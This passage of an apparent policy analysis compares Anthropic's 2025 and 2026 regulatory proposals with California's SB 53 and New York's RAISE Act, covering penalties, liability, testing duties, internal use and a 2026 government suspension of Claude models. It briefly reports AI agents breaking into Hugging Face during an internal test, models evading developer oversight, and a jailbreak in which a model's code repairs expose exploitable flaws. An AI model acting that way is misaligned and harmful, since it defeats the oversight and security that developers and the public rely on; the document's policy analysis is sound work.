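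The 2025 proposal keeps the published plan and the honesty rule from July 2024 but drops shared liability. Anthropic may have concluded from the veto that liability could not pass, although the two-page text gives no reason. Fines for material violations are a stronger incentive than public disapproval, but they do not solve the problem in the August letter, because a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it commits no violation.

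SB 53 also left out liability for catastrophic harm, as Transformer reported in September 2025. Transformer called it the most controversial part of SB 1047. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes the quality of a developer's plan a factor in deciding whether it took reasonable care.

### Penalties in California and New York

The RAISE Act's penalties changed considerably between the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and the amended act.

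| | 2025 proposal | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | No figure | $1 million per violation | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for a later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
| Who may seek it | The attorney general | Only the attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
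| False statements | Intentionally false or materially misleading ones about compliance | Materially false or misleading ones, unless reasonable and in good faith | Knowingly false or materially misleading ones, including omissions | The same as SB 53 |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for the transparency rules; safety employees can seek them over retaliation | Allowed | Not mentioned |
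| Right to cure | 30 days | None | None | None |
| Private right of action | Not mentioned | None for the transparency rules; safety employees can sue over retaliation | Expressly none | Expressly none |

SB 53 still did not specify a penalty amount when Bennett analysed the bill in July 2025. In New York, an amendment cut both maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Governor Hochul preferred a flat $1 million, so the higher maximum for repeat violations looks like a compromise. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this higher maximum among the remaining differences between the two states.

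The amendment made New York's rule on false statements stricter. The New York State Senate's text of June 2025 would have required the attorney general to prove that a company knew its statement was false or misleading. The amended act drops that requirement, although a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The amended act also covers statements about catastrophic risk in general, such as an executive's claim in an interview that a model is harmless, whereas the June text covered only statements in or about the documents that the act required.

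In both states, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to report incidents apply to every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it. The attorney general would have to rely on another statute to seek a penalty.

For large developers, the main weakness is that the fines are small relative to revenue. Anthropic's stated run rate in May 2026, meaning its recent revenue projected over a full year, was $47 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about 11 minutes and $3 million, New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation, in about 34 minutes. Even the $30 million that legislators removed from the RAISE Act would equal less than six hours of revenue. A $1 million fine would be more noticeable to a company just above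 the $500 million revenue threshold, which would need about 17 and a half hours to take in that much.

Suppose Anthropic released a model one day early by skipping a test, and one per cent of a day's revenue depended on the earlier release. At the May rate, the company would gain about $1.3 million, which is more than California's maximum fine for a single violation, so the gain would exceed the fine even if the state were certain to find out. The state might be able to count the skipped test and each misleading statement about it as separate violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them. An investigation would also take up management time and damage public trust, which may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

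New York has a separate penalty for companies that fail to register or that file false information. After notice and a hearing, the new state office can charge them $1,000 a day, plus any fees they owe. Anthropic earns $1,000 in less than a second, so the stronger incentive to comply is the rule that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration.

SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computing power would have risked a $100 million fine for a first violation. But these fines would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but they also apply when a company fails to publish a required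 document and nobody is harmed. Anthropic returned to scaled penalties in June 2026, this time linking them to revenue.

### Whether liability deters better than disclosure

One argument for liability is that it grows with the harm, while SB 53's fines are capped at $1 million. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and the developer would have to pay for all of it, the expected cost is $1 million, the same as paying the maximum fine with certainty. If the damage were $10 billion instead, the expected cost would rise to $10 million, but the maximum fine would not change. Liability also does not require legislators to know which tests work. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that developers understand their systems best and that the threat of liability would make them use that knowledge.

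But victims have to prove causation. A developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a textbook, that the attacker used several models, or that a better filter would not have stopped someone so determined. Victims may also lack records of the model's responses to the attacker. If they could win only one case in four, the expected cost in the example would fall to $250,000. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to it. The enacted laws do not require this.

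Legislators can also define when a developer is responsible for someone else's crime. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 set three conditions for treating harm by a human attacker as the result of a developer's activities. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm through better design, security or safety procedures. In the nerve agent case, the missing filter would probably satisfy the last condition. Whether the developer's activities were a substantial factor would depend on how much the model had helped. This test applied to the state's enforcement of the act, not to victims' lawsuits, and the amendment removed it.

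Causation is a much smaller problem for a disclosure law. To fine a company for breaking its own plan, the attorney general has to compare the plan with what the company did, but does not have to show that anyone was harmed. Fines under such a law are therefore easier to win than damages, though far smaller.

Insolvency limits liability in the worst cases. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million because it cannot lose more than it has. If it considers only money, it will refuse to spend $20 million to remove the risk, even though the expected harm to society is fifty times that amount. This problem is most serious for disasters such as pandemics, which are among the main reasons for regulating frontier AI. It is less serious near the state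 laws' $1 billion threshold, which equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at the May rate, or two years' revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million.

SB 1047's rule on corporate structure would have stopped a company from hiding its assets in an affiliate, but it would not have helped if the whole group lacked the money to pay damages. Compulsory insurance would help more, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect the company's precautions before anything goes wrong. Anthropic mentioned insurance in its August 2024 letter but left it out of the 2025 proposal.

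Liability also fails to deter a chief executive who sincerely thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero, because that executive will expect to pay nothing, however large the damages might be. A duty to run tests or accept an audit can still influence such an executive. In making its case for deterrence in the July 2024 letter, Anthropic suggested that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk should like the approach because they could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but that choice would also put everyone else at risk.

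Liability could make developers too cautious. A company that fears an enormous judgment might withhold a model that would help medical researchers, or stop publishing open models. A reasonable care standard reduces this risk, because a developer that took sensible precautions owes nothing even if its model contributes to a disaster. The risk would be greater under strict liability, where a developer pays regardless of how careful it was. But "reasonable" is hard to define in a field without settled methods, so lawyers may still advise delay. They may also advise against running or recording tests, because a bad result could later prove that the company knew of the danger. Compulsory disclosure counters this incentive to avoid testing, which is a good reason for lawmakers to combine it with liability.

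### Safety plans as evidence of reasonable care

Published plans can also help plaintiffs. Transformer noted in September 2025 that the plans SB 53 requires create a public record that judges and juries could use to assess what counts as "reasonable care" or an industry standard. Anthropic could make the same argument for its 2025 proposal, which requires similar documents and does not change tort law.

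In the nerve agent case, the families' lawyer could show the jury the company's promise to install a filter and then prove that the company never installed it. Because the plan named nerve agents as a danger, the company could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. If other developers had promised filters in their published plans and installed them, the lawyer could also argue that the precaution was feasible and normal. Without a disclosure law, the families would have to sue before they could demand most of these documents, and they might not know enough to sue.

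Lawmakers in both states wrote in their legislative findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. These findings create no duty, but a lawyer could cite them against a company that argued it owed the public nothing beyond the required paperwork.

Defendants can use the plans too. A developer that followed a plan resembling everyone else's will say that it met the industry standard. That standard may be low, since the twelve plans that Stelling and colleagues examined scored poorly. Courts need not accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable, but a jury with no technical training may find it hard to conclude that every leading company was careless. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

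SB 1047 would have directed courts to treat the quality of a plan as relevant, and Anthropic requested the same in July 2024. Under the later laws, lawyers will have to persuade each judge that it is relevant, and they will have fewer documents to use. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records for five years after a model was withdrawn, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended act, like SB 53, requires them to keep only the unredacted versions of what they publish, for five years.

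## Required testing before release

When critics say that Anthropic's 2025 proposal lacked required testing, they can mean several different things. A law can ask a developer to do up to five things with tests, listed here from the lightest burden to the heaviest:

1. Describe the tests it uses.
2. Run the tests it has described.
3. Run tests that a legislature or regulator has chosen.
4. Submit the model to testing by outsiders or the government.
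5. Withhold a model that fails.

A law can impose a heavy duty without the lighter ones. For example, a government could test every model without having the power to stop any release. The table places four texts on this scale: Anthropic's two-page outline, the act the California Legislature passed, the bill the New York State Senate passed in June 2025, and the Senate amendment that replaced it.

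| Duty | 2025 proposal | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the tests | Yes, in the SDF and the system card | Yes, in the framework and the transparency report | Yes, "in detail", in a safety protocol | Yes, as in SB 53, but the framework must go into "detail" |
| Run the tests described | Yes: "develop and follow" | Yes: "write, implement, comply with" | Yes: "implement" | Yes, in the same words as SB 53 |
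| Run tests set by law | No | No | No particular test, but a list of questions for the tests to answer | No |
| Submit to outside testing | No | No, only a summary of how far outsiders took part | No | No, only the same summary |
| Withhold a model that fails | Only if the company's own plan says so | Only if the company's own plan says so | Yes, if release would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Only if the company's own plan says so |

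A company must follow its SDF, so skipping a test promised there would be a breach. The objection is therefore overstated if it means that a company could lawfully skip its tests. The system card also creates a practical deadline, because a company can't summarise test results at launch if it has none.

The company must "confirm separately that it has implemented its SDF" and related procedures "prior to frontier model deployment", but the last phrase could apply to either the confirming or the implementing. If it applies to the confirming, an officer has to confirm before launch. Otherwise, the company could confirm a month after launch that everything had been in place beforehand.

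Anthropic's proposal does not specify which abilities a company must test for, how hard the testers must try, or which version of the model they must use. It uses "thresholds" only to decide which companies the law covers, not to limit how dangerous a model may be. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. But the company still picks the thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

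### Two plans for the same model

Suppose two large developers, Firm A and Firm B, finish identical models. Under Firm A's plan, outside biologists will give 100 untrained volunteers a written exercise in producing a pathogen, and 50 of them will use the model with its safeguards switched off. Firm A will not release the model if it raises the success rate by more than five percentage points. Under Firm B's plan, its own staff will ask the model 50 multiple-choice questions about biology, and the firm will release the model unless it scores above 95%.

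In Firm A's trial, five of the unaided volunteers (10%) and 11 of those with the model (22%) succeed, so Firm A must hold the model back until it has fixed the problem. Firm B's copy answers 44 of the 50 questions correctly (88%). Firm B releases it that afternoon and truthfully certifies that it followed its plan.

Both firms have complied with the 2025 proposal, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. If Firm A had released its model anyway, California could have fined it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Firm B would owe nothing for releasing the same model, because the fine depends on what a company promised in its framework.

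Disclosure helps a little. A specialist who compared the two plans would see that Firm B had never measured how much its model helps a novice, and could say so publicly. But most readers would see a score of 88% against a limit of 95% and assume the model had passed. If Firm A described its failed trial in its system card, its model might well look more dangerous than Firm B's.

New York's bill of June 2025 would have been harder for Firm B to satisfy. The firm's safety protocol would have had to describe protections that, if carried out, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm." It would also have had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. A prosecutor could have argued that a short quiz met neither requirement. The amended act dropped both requirements, and SB 53 never had them.

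Firm A could also legally escape its limit by relaxing it. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, but doesn't specify whether the change can take effect before it is published. Firm A could therefore raise its limit from five points to 15 on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, publish the change and its justification three weeks later, and argue that it had complied throughout. Anthropic's text is arguably stricter. It requires a company to display the SDF under which it is "currently" developing and evaluating models, so the website would have to show the new limit at once.

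### The report on release day

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A small company could therefore publish a complete report on a very capable model without saying whether it had tested the model.

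SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer may put these summaries in a system card, so companies that already publish system cards don't need a second document. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same rules.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described these reports as coming before a company deploys a powerful new model. The act also lets a company publish at launch, and most companies probably will, because publishing earlier would alert competitors to the new model. Outsiders then have no time to object before the release. The law requires no waiting period after publication and no minimum gap between the last test and the launch, so a company could finish testing the night before. No official reads the report in advance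 or approves the release.

SB 53 lets developers set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report, as long as their frameworks explain those criteria. Anthropic's proposal instead requires a new system card when a developer adds "a substantial and new capability". A developer that removed a safeguard from an existing model would add no capability and would apparently owe no new system card, although the change could make the model much more dangerous. Under SB 53, the same change might count as a substantial modification, depending on the developer's framework.

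### What counts as deployment

The 2025 proposal attaches its main duties to deployment but never defines the word. In his July 2025 review of the proposal, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI and Google were already gaming what counted as the time of deployment or as a new model, and he wanted the rules to address this.

A company can delay publishing a system card by first opening the model to the public under a label such as "preview" or "experimental". People use the model for ordinary work, and some weeks later the company announces the general release and publishes the card, which it can then describe as on time. Anthropic's phrase "at the time of deployment" doesn't prevent this, because the company decides which of the two dates counts as the deployment.

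SB 53 mostly covers limited releases. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A release to a single customer counts, whatever the developer calls it. So does a launch restricted to chosen organisations, such as that of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that only selected customers could use in spring 2026.

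The definition has one exception, for access that a company gives to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Without it, a developer would have to publish a report before giving outside evaluators access, which would discourage outside testing. A company might try to claim the exception for a preview by saying that its purpose was to collect feedback. That claim would be hard to defend if the service had millions of users or charged money. A free trial with a few thousand volunteers is less clear, and no court is known to have ruled on such a case.

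### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, to write code or help with research. During that time, an outsider can steal the model, or the model can act against its developer or escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. A law that applies only from deployment does not cover this period, and the 2025 proposal requires no system card for a model that is never released.

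SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". The company must comply with its framework.

The second part is a confidential report that a large developer sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. If it fails to send a required summary, the attorney general can seek the usual penalty of up to $1 million.

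This gives a public authority a limited view of models that nobody outside the company has used, which Anthropic's proposal would not have done. The summary can arrive almost three months after the company starts using the model, so it can't serve as a check beforehand. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assesses rarely has little to send, and its own framework determines how often it must assess. The act requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries. It lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but its list of documents they may share omits the summaries. It also gives no clear instruction about what an official should do after reading something alarming in one.

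New York adopted the same duty and improved on two of these points. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the new state office's agreement, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. In spring 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide to help companies report risks from internal use, which Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* mentioned in its news summary.

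New York's June 2025 bill went further by defining "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" as well as to offer it to others, with exceptions for developing and evaluating the model and for complying with the law. A company would have had to meet every condition for a public release before using a new model to work on its own code. The exception for evaluation covered the model itself "or other frontier models", but the exception for training and development covered only the model itself. On a natural reading, a company that used one model to help build its successor was therefore deploying the first one. Companies now do a good deal of their research that way, so the definition would have covered some of their most sensitive work. The amendment replaced it with California's definition.

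### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The same bill was the only one of the four texts that banned dangerous releases outright. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning harm on a catastrophic scale. A separate clause required them to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against the same risk before deployment.

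The ban did not depend on any particular test, and other parts of the bill would have made it enforceable. The attorney general could have asked to see the safety protocol with almost no redactions, and could have sought a court order. Developers would have had to keep detailed test records, so New York could have hired experts to repeat Firm B's quiz from those records, shown a judge how little it measured, and asked for the model's withdrawal before anyone was hurt.

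The bill's weak point was that it did not define "unreasonable", so a developer could not know in advance how much risk was too much. That might have led a cautious company to hold back a useful model, and a reckless one could have released its model and argued about the word in court. The attorney general would also have had to find out about a dangerous model and act quickly, because the bill did not require official approval before release. But judges apply similarly open-ended standards to carelessness in other industries, and the required records would have given them evidence.

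On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that replaced this text, according to the law firm Wiley. The new article has no ban and no duty to install appropriate safeguards. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, much of its wording comes from California's law. California's law has no ban either. New York can still stop a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state, but only if the developer fails to register or to pay its share of the office's costs.

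California's history is similar. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, contained a similar ban. Both legislatures passed such a ban, but it was dropped after the bill reached the governor. Anthropic's proposal was less of an outlier than its critics suggest, because it left out a ban that neither state has kept.

### Whether tests set by law would go out of date

Anthropic left the choice of tests to companies mainly because it expected evaluation methods to go out of date quickly, and events have supported that prediction. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reported that models were becoming too capable for existing tests to measure how well they hack. Without new tests, policymakers and companies' security teams would have no clear way to predict what a model could do or judge whether they could deploy it safely.

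An outdated test does particular harm when the law makes a model's release depend on it. Suppose a 2025 statute barred the release of any model that scored above 80% on a named set of hacking problems. If every new model soon scored 95%, the rule would block all of them, including those that could do no more damage than software already on the market. Companies would then press the legislature to raise the limit or drop it. A test that is too narrow could instead allow the release of a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to measure in 2025.

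Tests that companies choose can also become outdated. Firm B's quiz would be just as outdated if a legislature had written it. Companies can replace a bad test faster than a legislature can, but they have less reason to if they can release on schedule by using the old one. Anthropic's argument therefore doesn't show that developers should be the ones to keep the tests up to date.

New York's June 2025 bill took a middle course by listing questions for a company's testing procedure to address. These included whether someone could misuse or modify the model or run it with more computing power, whether it could escape the control of its developer or user, and whether someone could combine it with other software, or use it to build another frontier model, in a way that made critical harm more likely. Such questions go out of date much more slowly than test scores, and each company could use the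 latest method of answering them. A law could also require a company to test the final version of a model with its safeguards switched off, without naming a specific test.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the federal government do the testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which they introduced on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, would have the Department of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of systems above a computing-power threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On request, they would also have to hand over materials that could include code, model weights and training data, according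 to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

A department can presumably revise its tests without going back to Congress, so the worry about outdated methods is weaker against this bill than against a test written into statute. Practical objections are stronger. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the department 90 days from enactment to start the programme, which is very little time to recruit people who can test frontier models when the companies are competing for them too. If the department fell behind, developers would either wait for months or receive a hasty pass that the public might trust too much. A government store of several companies' model weights would also attract foreign spies.

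The bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. But Anthropic's revenue was running at about $129 million a day in May 2026, so the minimum fine would be less than 1% of that. A developer that size might pay it for a few weeks to beat a rival to market. The threat of a court order or a higher fine would be a stronger deterrent.

By June 2026 the Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to committee. That month Anthropic asked Congress to require testing and to let the government block dangerous deployments. Within a year of warning against rigid standards, the company had come to accept that a legislature could require tests without preventing them from being updated.

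### What the federal government did in 2026

The executive branch began to influence releases even though Congress had not passed a testing law. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos, as Transformer reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Officials were apparently worried that the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking skills. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers, a concern unrelated to the model's safety.

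The White House had no specific legal authority to block a deployment and no published threshold for when it would. Anthropic could in theory have refused, at the risk of damaging its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, thought the government might have good reason to control such models but objected that it was making up the rules as it went along.

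President Trump then signed an executive order on testing. According to Quartz, it calls for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models before release, but doesn't make review mandatory. Many Democrats called it insufficient. On the five-step scale, the order falls at the step where developers are invited, but not required, to submit their models.

Within days of that report, in mid-June 2026, the government used other means to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It issued an export control directive, a type of order that normally restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic confirmed the directive on its website.

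The reasons are disputed, and the fullest account comes from Mowshowitz, a critic of the decision. He wrote in *AI #173* that the administration blamed a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, which Amazon had reported to it. Officials complained that Dario Amodei had not taken the matter seriously enough when they called him. By Mowshowitz's account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix a piece of code. Fable would find and repair the security flaws, and an attacker could work out from the repairs how to exploit the original code. Fable refused direct requests to attack a server.

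Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model much worse at programming, because finding a flaw is part of repairing it. He added that two models already on the market, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had easily identified the same weaknesses. If he is right, the suspension did little to protect anyone. An official could reply that Fable might find flaws the older models would miss, and that the government could not wait for proof while the public was using the model. Neither side could settle the point without an agreed test.

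Fable 5 returned around early July, according to Axios, so the suspension lasted two to three weeks. Anthropic said at the time that it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to measure the outcomes and impact of a jailbreak. Such a measure would have been useful before the suspension, because the argument was largely about how much harm this jailbreak made possible.

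These events weaken Anthropic's 2025 case against government standards. In 2026 the government had very few such standards, and it still shut down two of Anthropic's products. A developer that knew the test and the limit in advance could at least have prepared for them. Still, a testing law might not have prevented the suspension, because an administration could use export controls even against a model that had passed every required test.

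Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. Whether they met that deadline is unconfirmed. Classification would keep dangerous details from attackers, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a decision to block a model followed from the test results. State disclosure laws might not make those results public. SB 53 lets developers redact their reports to protect national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer that agreed by contract to keep the government's findings secret could therefore leave them out of its transparency report.

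## How far Anthropic's June 2026 framework answers the objections

Eleven months after it proposed a transparency law, Anthropic told governments that transparency was no longer sufficient. Its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for Congress, would require developers to test their most capable models, use outside evaluators and answer to a government agency. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released with the framework, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

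### Why Amodei wanted to go beyond transparency

Amodei still thinks transparency was the right policy for its time. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that models might one day misbehave on their own or help people make biological weapons, but not what form those dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. He said Anthropic had met this problem repeatedly with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company fixed its requirements in advance, minor ones were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. He gave no data for the 95%, so it is probably an illustration. Laws are also much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

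Amodei's main evidence that the situation had changed was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed regulating them the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation safety in the United States.

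This evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers. On biology and loss of control, Amodei was making a forecast, as he had been in 2025. He argued that Congress can take several years to act, so waiting for equally clear evidence would mean acting too late. That argument is reasonable, but it was just as strong in July 2025.

Shakeel Hashim had complained that Amodei kept switching between two defences of transparency, and the essay uses both. Amodei called transparency the right approach given what anyone knew, and also wrote that such modest measures "felt like all that was possible". His account of Anthropic's earlier position is a little generous, because he included the reporting of critical safety incidents in the approach the company had settled on, and its July 2025 proposal did not require that.

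### What the new text covers

The framework's rules would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's. The spending test, like the one Anthropic suggested in 2025, would cover laboratories whose revenue is too low for either state to count them as large.

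| | 2025 proposal | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None | At least one independent evaluator, within six months of enactment |
| Incident reports | None | To a government agency, within 15 days |
| Penalties | No amount given; 30-day right to cure | Rise with repeated violations and global annual revenue; no rate given and no right to cure |
| Compensation for victims | Not mentioned | Existing state claims survive; no new right to sue |
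| Tests | Those the company's own plan promises | Tests for four named risks |
| Power to stop a release | None | A list of options |

The four risks are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Cyber operations are an addition, since the 2025 definition did not list cyberattacks. The new testing duty leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which that definition included. A developer would not have to test whether its model helps people make nerve agents, although Anthropic recommends a general definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which includes such weapons.

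The testing duty also leaves the methods to developers, who would have to test for each risk and publish a summary. A firm could still test its model with a short biology quiz, but an outsider would now have to assess the firm's reasoning publicly.

Anthropic also closed some smaller gaps. A company would need a new system card if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards, even if the model was no more capable than earlier ones. Companies could no longer redact "confidential business information" as a category separate from trade secrets. However, the system card duty applies only to models released for "general access". A launch restricted to chosen customers, like Mythos's, would apparently need no card, though SB 53 requires a report for such a launch. The public would have to wait for the company's next general risk report, due at least every six months.

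### The independent evaluator

The evaluator would see unredacted versions of the company's latest risk report and system cards, get access to its most capable models, and could question the company about them. It would then publish a review of the risk report, covering the quality of the reasoning, whether the redactions were justified, and any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review.

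The outside review in Anthropic's June 2026 framework goes well beyond the 2025 proposal, but it is closer to a third-party evaluation than to an audit. The evaluator would judge whether the company's account of its risks was sound. Anthropic doesn't ask it to check whether the company followed its own safety framework, or give it a right to inspect internal records. The company would still certify its own compliance with that safety framework, now once a year and to the agency. A good evaluator would probably notice if the result of a promised test was missing, but might not discover that managers had skipped the test and made up a result. Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach, with an auditor who checks compliance but need not judge how dangerous the models are. A legislature could sensibly require both kinds of review.

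The developer would also choose its evaluator, at least at first. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the most lenient one, which it calls "evaluator shopping". The framework would require evaluators to certify their independence. It also suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that the government or a common industry fund pay for the work. Because these last measures are only suggestions, it is possible that none of them will exist six months after enactment.

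The framework also doesn't require an evaluator to finish its work before a developer releases a model. Developers must engage an evaluator "regularly", which Anthropic doesn't define, and the evaluator reviews the most recent risk report. A company could therefore publish a report in January, release a much more capable model in February and receive no outside review of that model until after the July report.

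Anthropic's rules on whistleblowers could help fill these gaps. They would protect contractors as well as employees, and ban contracts that stop people from reporting concerns to the authorities. California's legislators dropped contractors from SB 53, which protects only certain employees.

### Incidents and penalties

Anthropic's framework takes its 15-day deadline for incident reports from California, and its rule for when the 15 days begin is close to New York's. They would begin when a developer discovers an incident or learns facts that would lead it to reasonably believe one had occurred. The framework improves on both state laws by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights, for example by a foreign intelligence service, even if nobody was hurt.

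The rest of the definition follows the state laws and still depends mainly on death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, lawyers could have had the same argument under Anthropic's wording as under California's. Anthropic also left out the states' 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The new penalties could be much larger than the states' fines, but Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of revenue they would be. At the annual revenue rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, even 0.01% would be $4.7 million, more than four times California's maximum for a single violation.

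Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but its list of offences doesn't include failing to do so. The list covers failing to conduct required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and a separate clause covers misrepresentation. Under a literal reading, a company that ignored its safety framework and admitted doing so might pay no penalty. The 2025 proposal was stricter here because it penalised "material violations" in general. The omission may be a drafting oversight, and a legislature could fix it by adding a line.

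Anthropic proposes to preserve victims' existing rights to sue. Following a federal law would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption that it had acted properly under state law. The families of people killed in an attack could still sue for negligence, and could use the risk reports and the evaluator's reviews as evidence. But Anthropic does not revive its 2024 idea of making developers share liability when a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe. It does not propose compulsory insurance either, so a developer could still be too poor to pay for a disaster.

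### Options for blocking a model

Anthropic's summary page says the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The framework itself is more tentative. It describes "possible approaches" that legislators can combine as they like, and says they could begin with lighter regulation.

In the approach it sets out, an agency would read the company's documents and the evaluator's review. It could act on any of four grounds:

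1. A required document or evaluation is missing.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for each remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the listed grounds, never on its own assessment of the risk.

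That last restriction would make the choice of evaluator decisive. Suppose a strict evaluator would find that a new model poses a significant biological risk and a lenient one would not. If the company hired the lenient one, the agency couldn't block the model just because its own scientists disagreed. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or was rushed. It is reasonable to protect developers from hostile officials, but the restriction works badly unless someone other than the developer picks the evaluator.

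Days after Anthropic published the framework, the government suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which showed the need for protection. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's safeguards allow faster action against "imminent" risks, and that the government had just treated Fable as an imminent risk and given 90 minutes' notice. Unless Congress defined "imminent", the same thing could happen under the new law. Anthropic does suggest that such an emergency order lapse after a set period if no court upholds it.

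### Preemption

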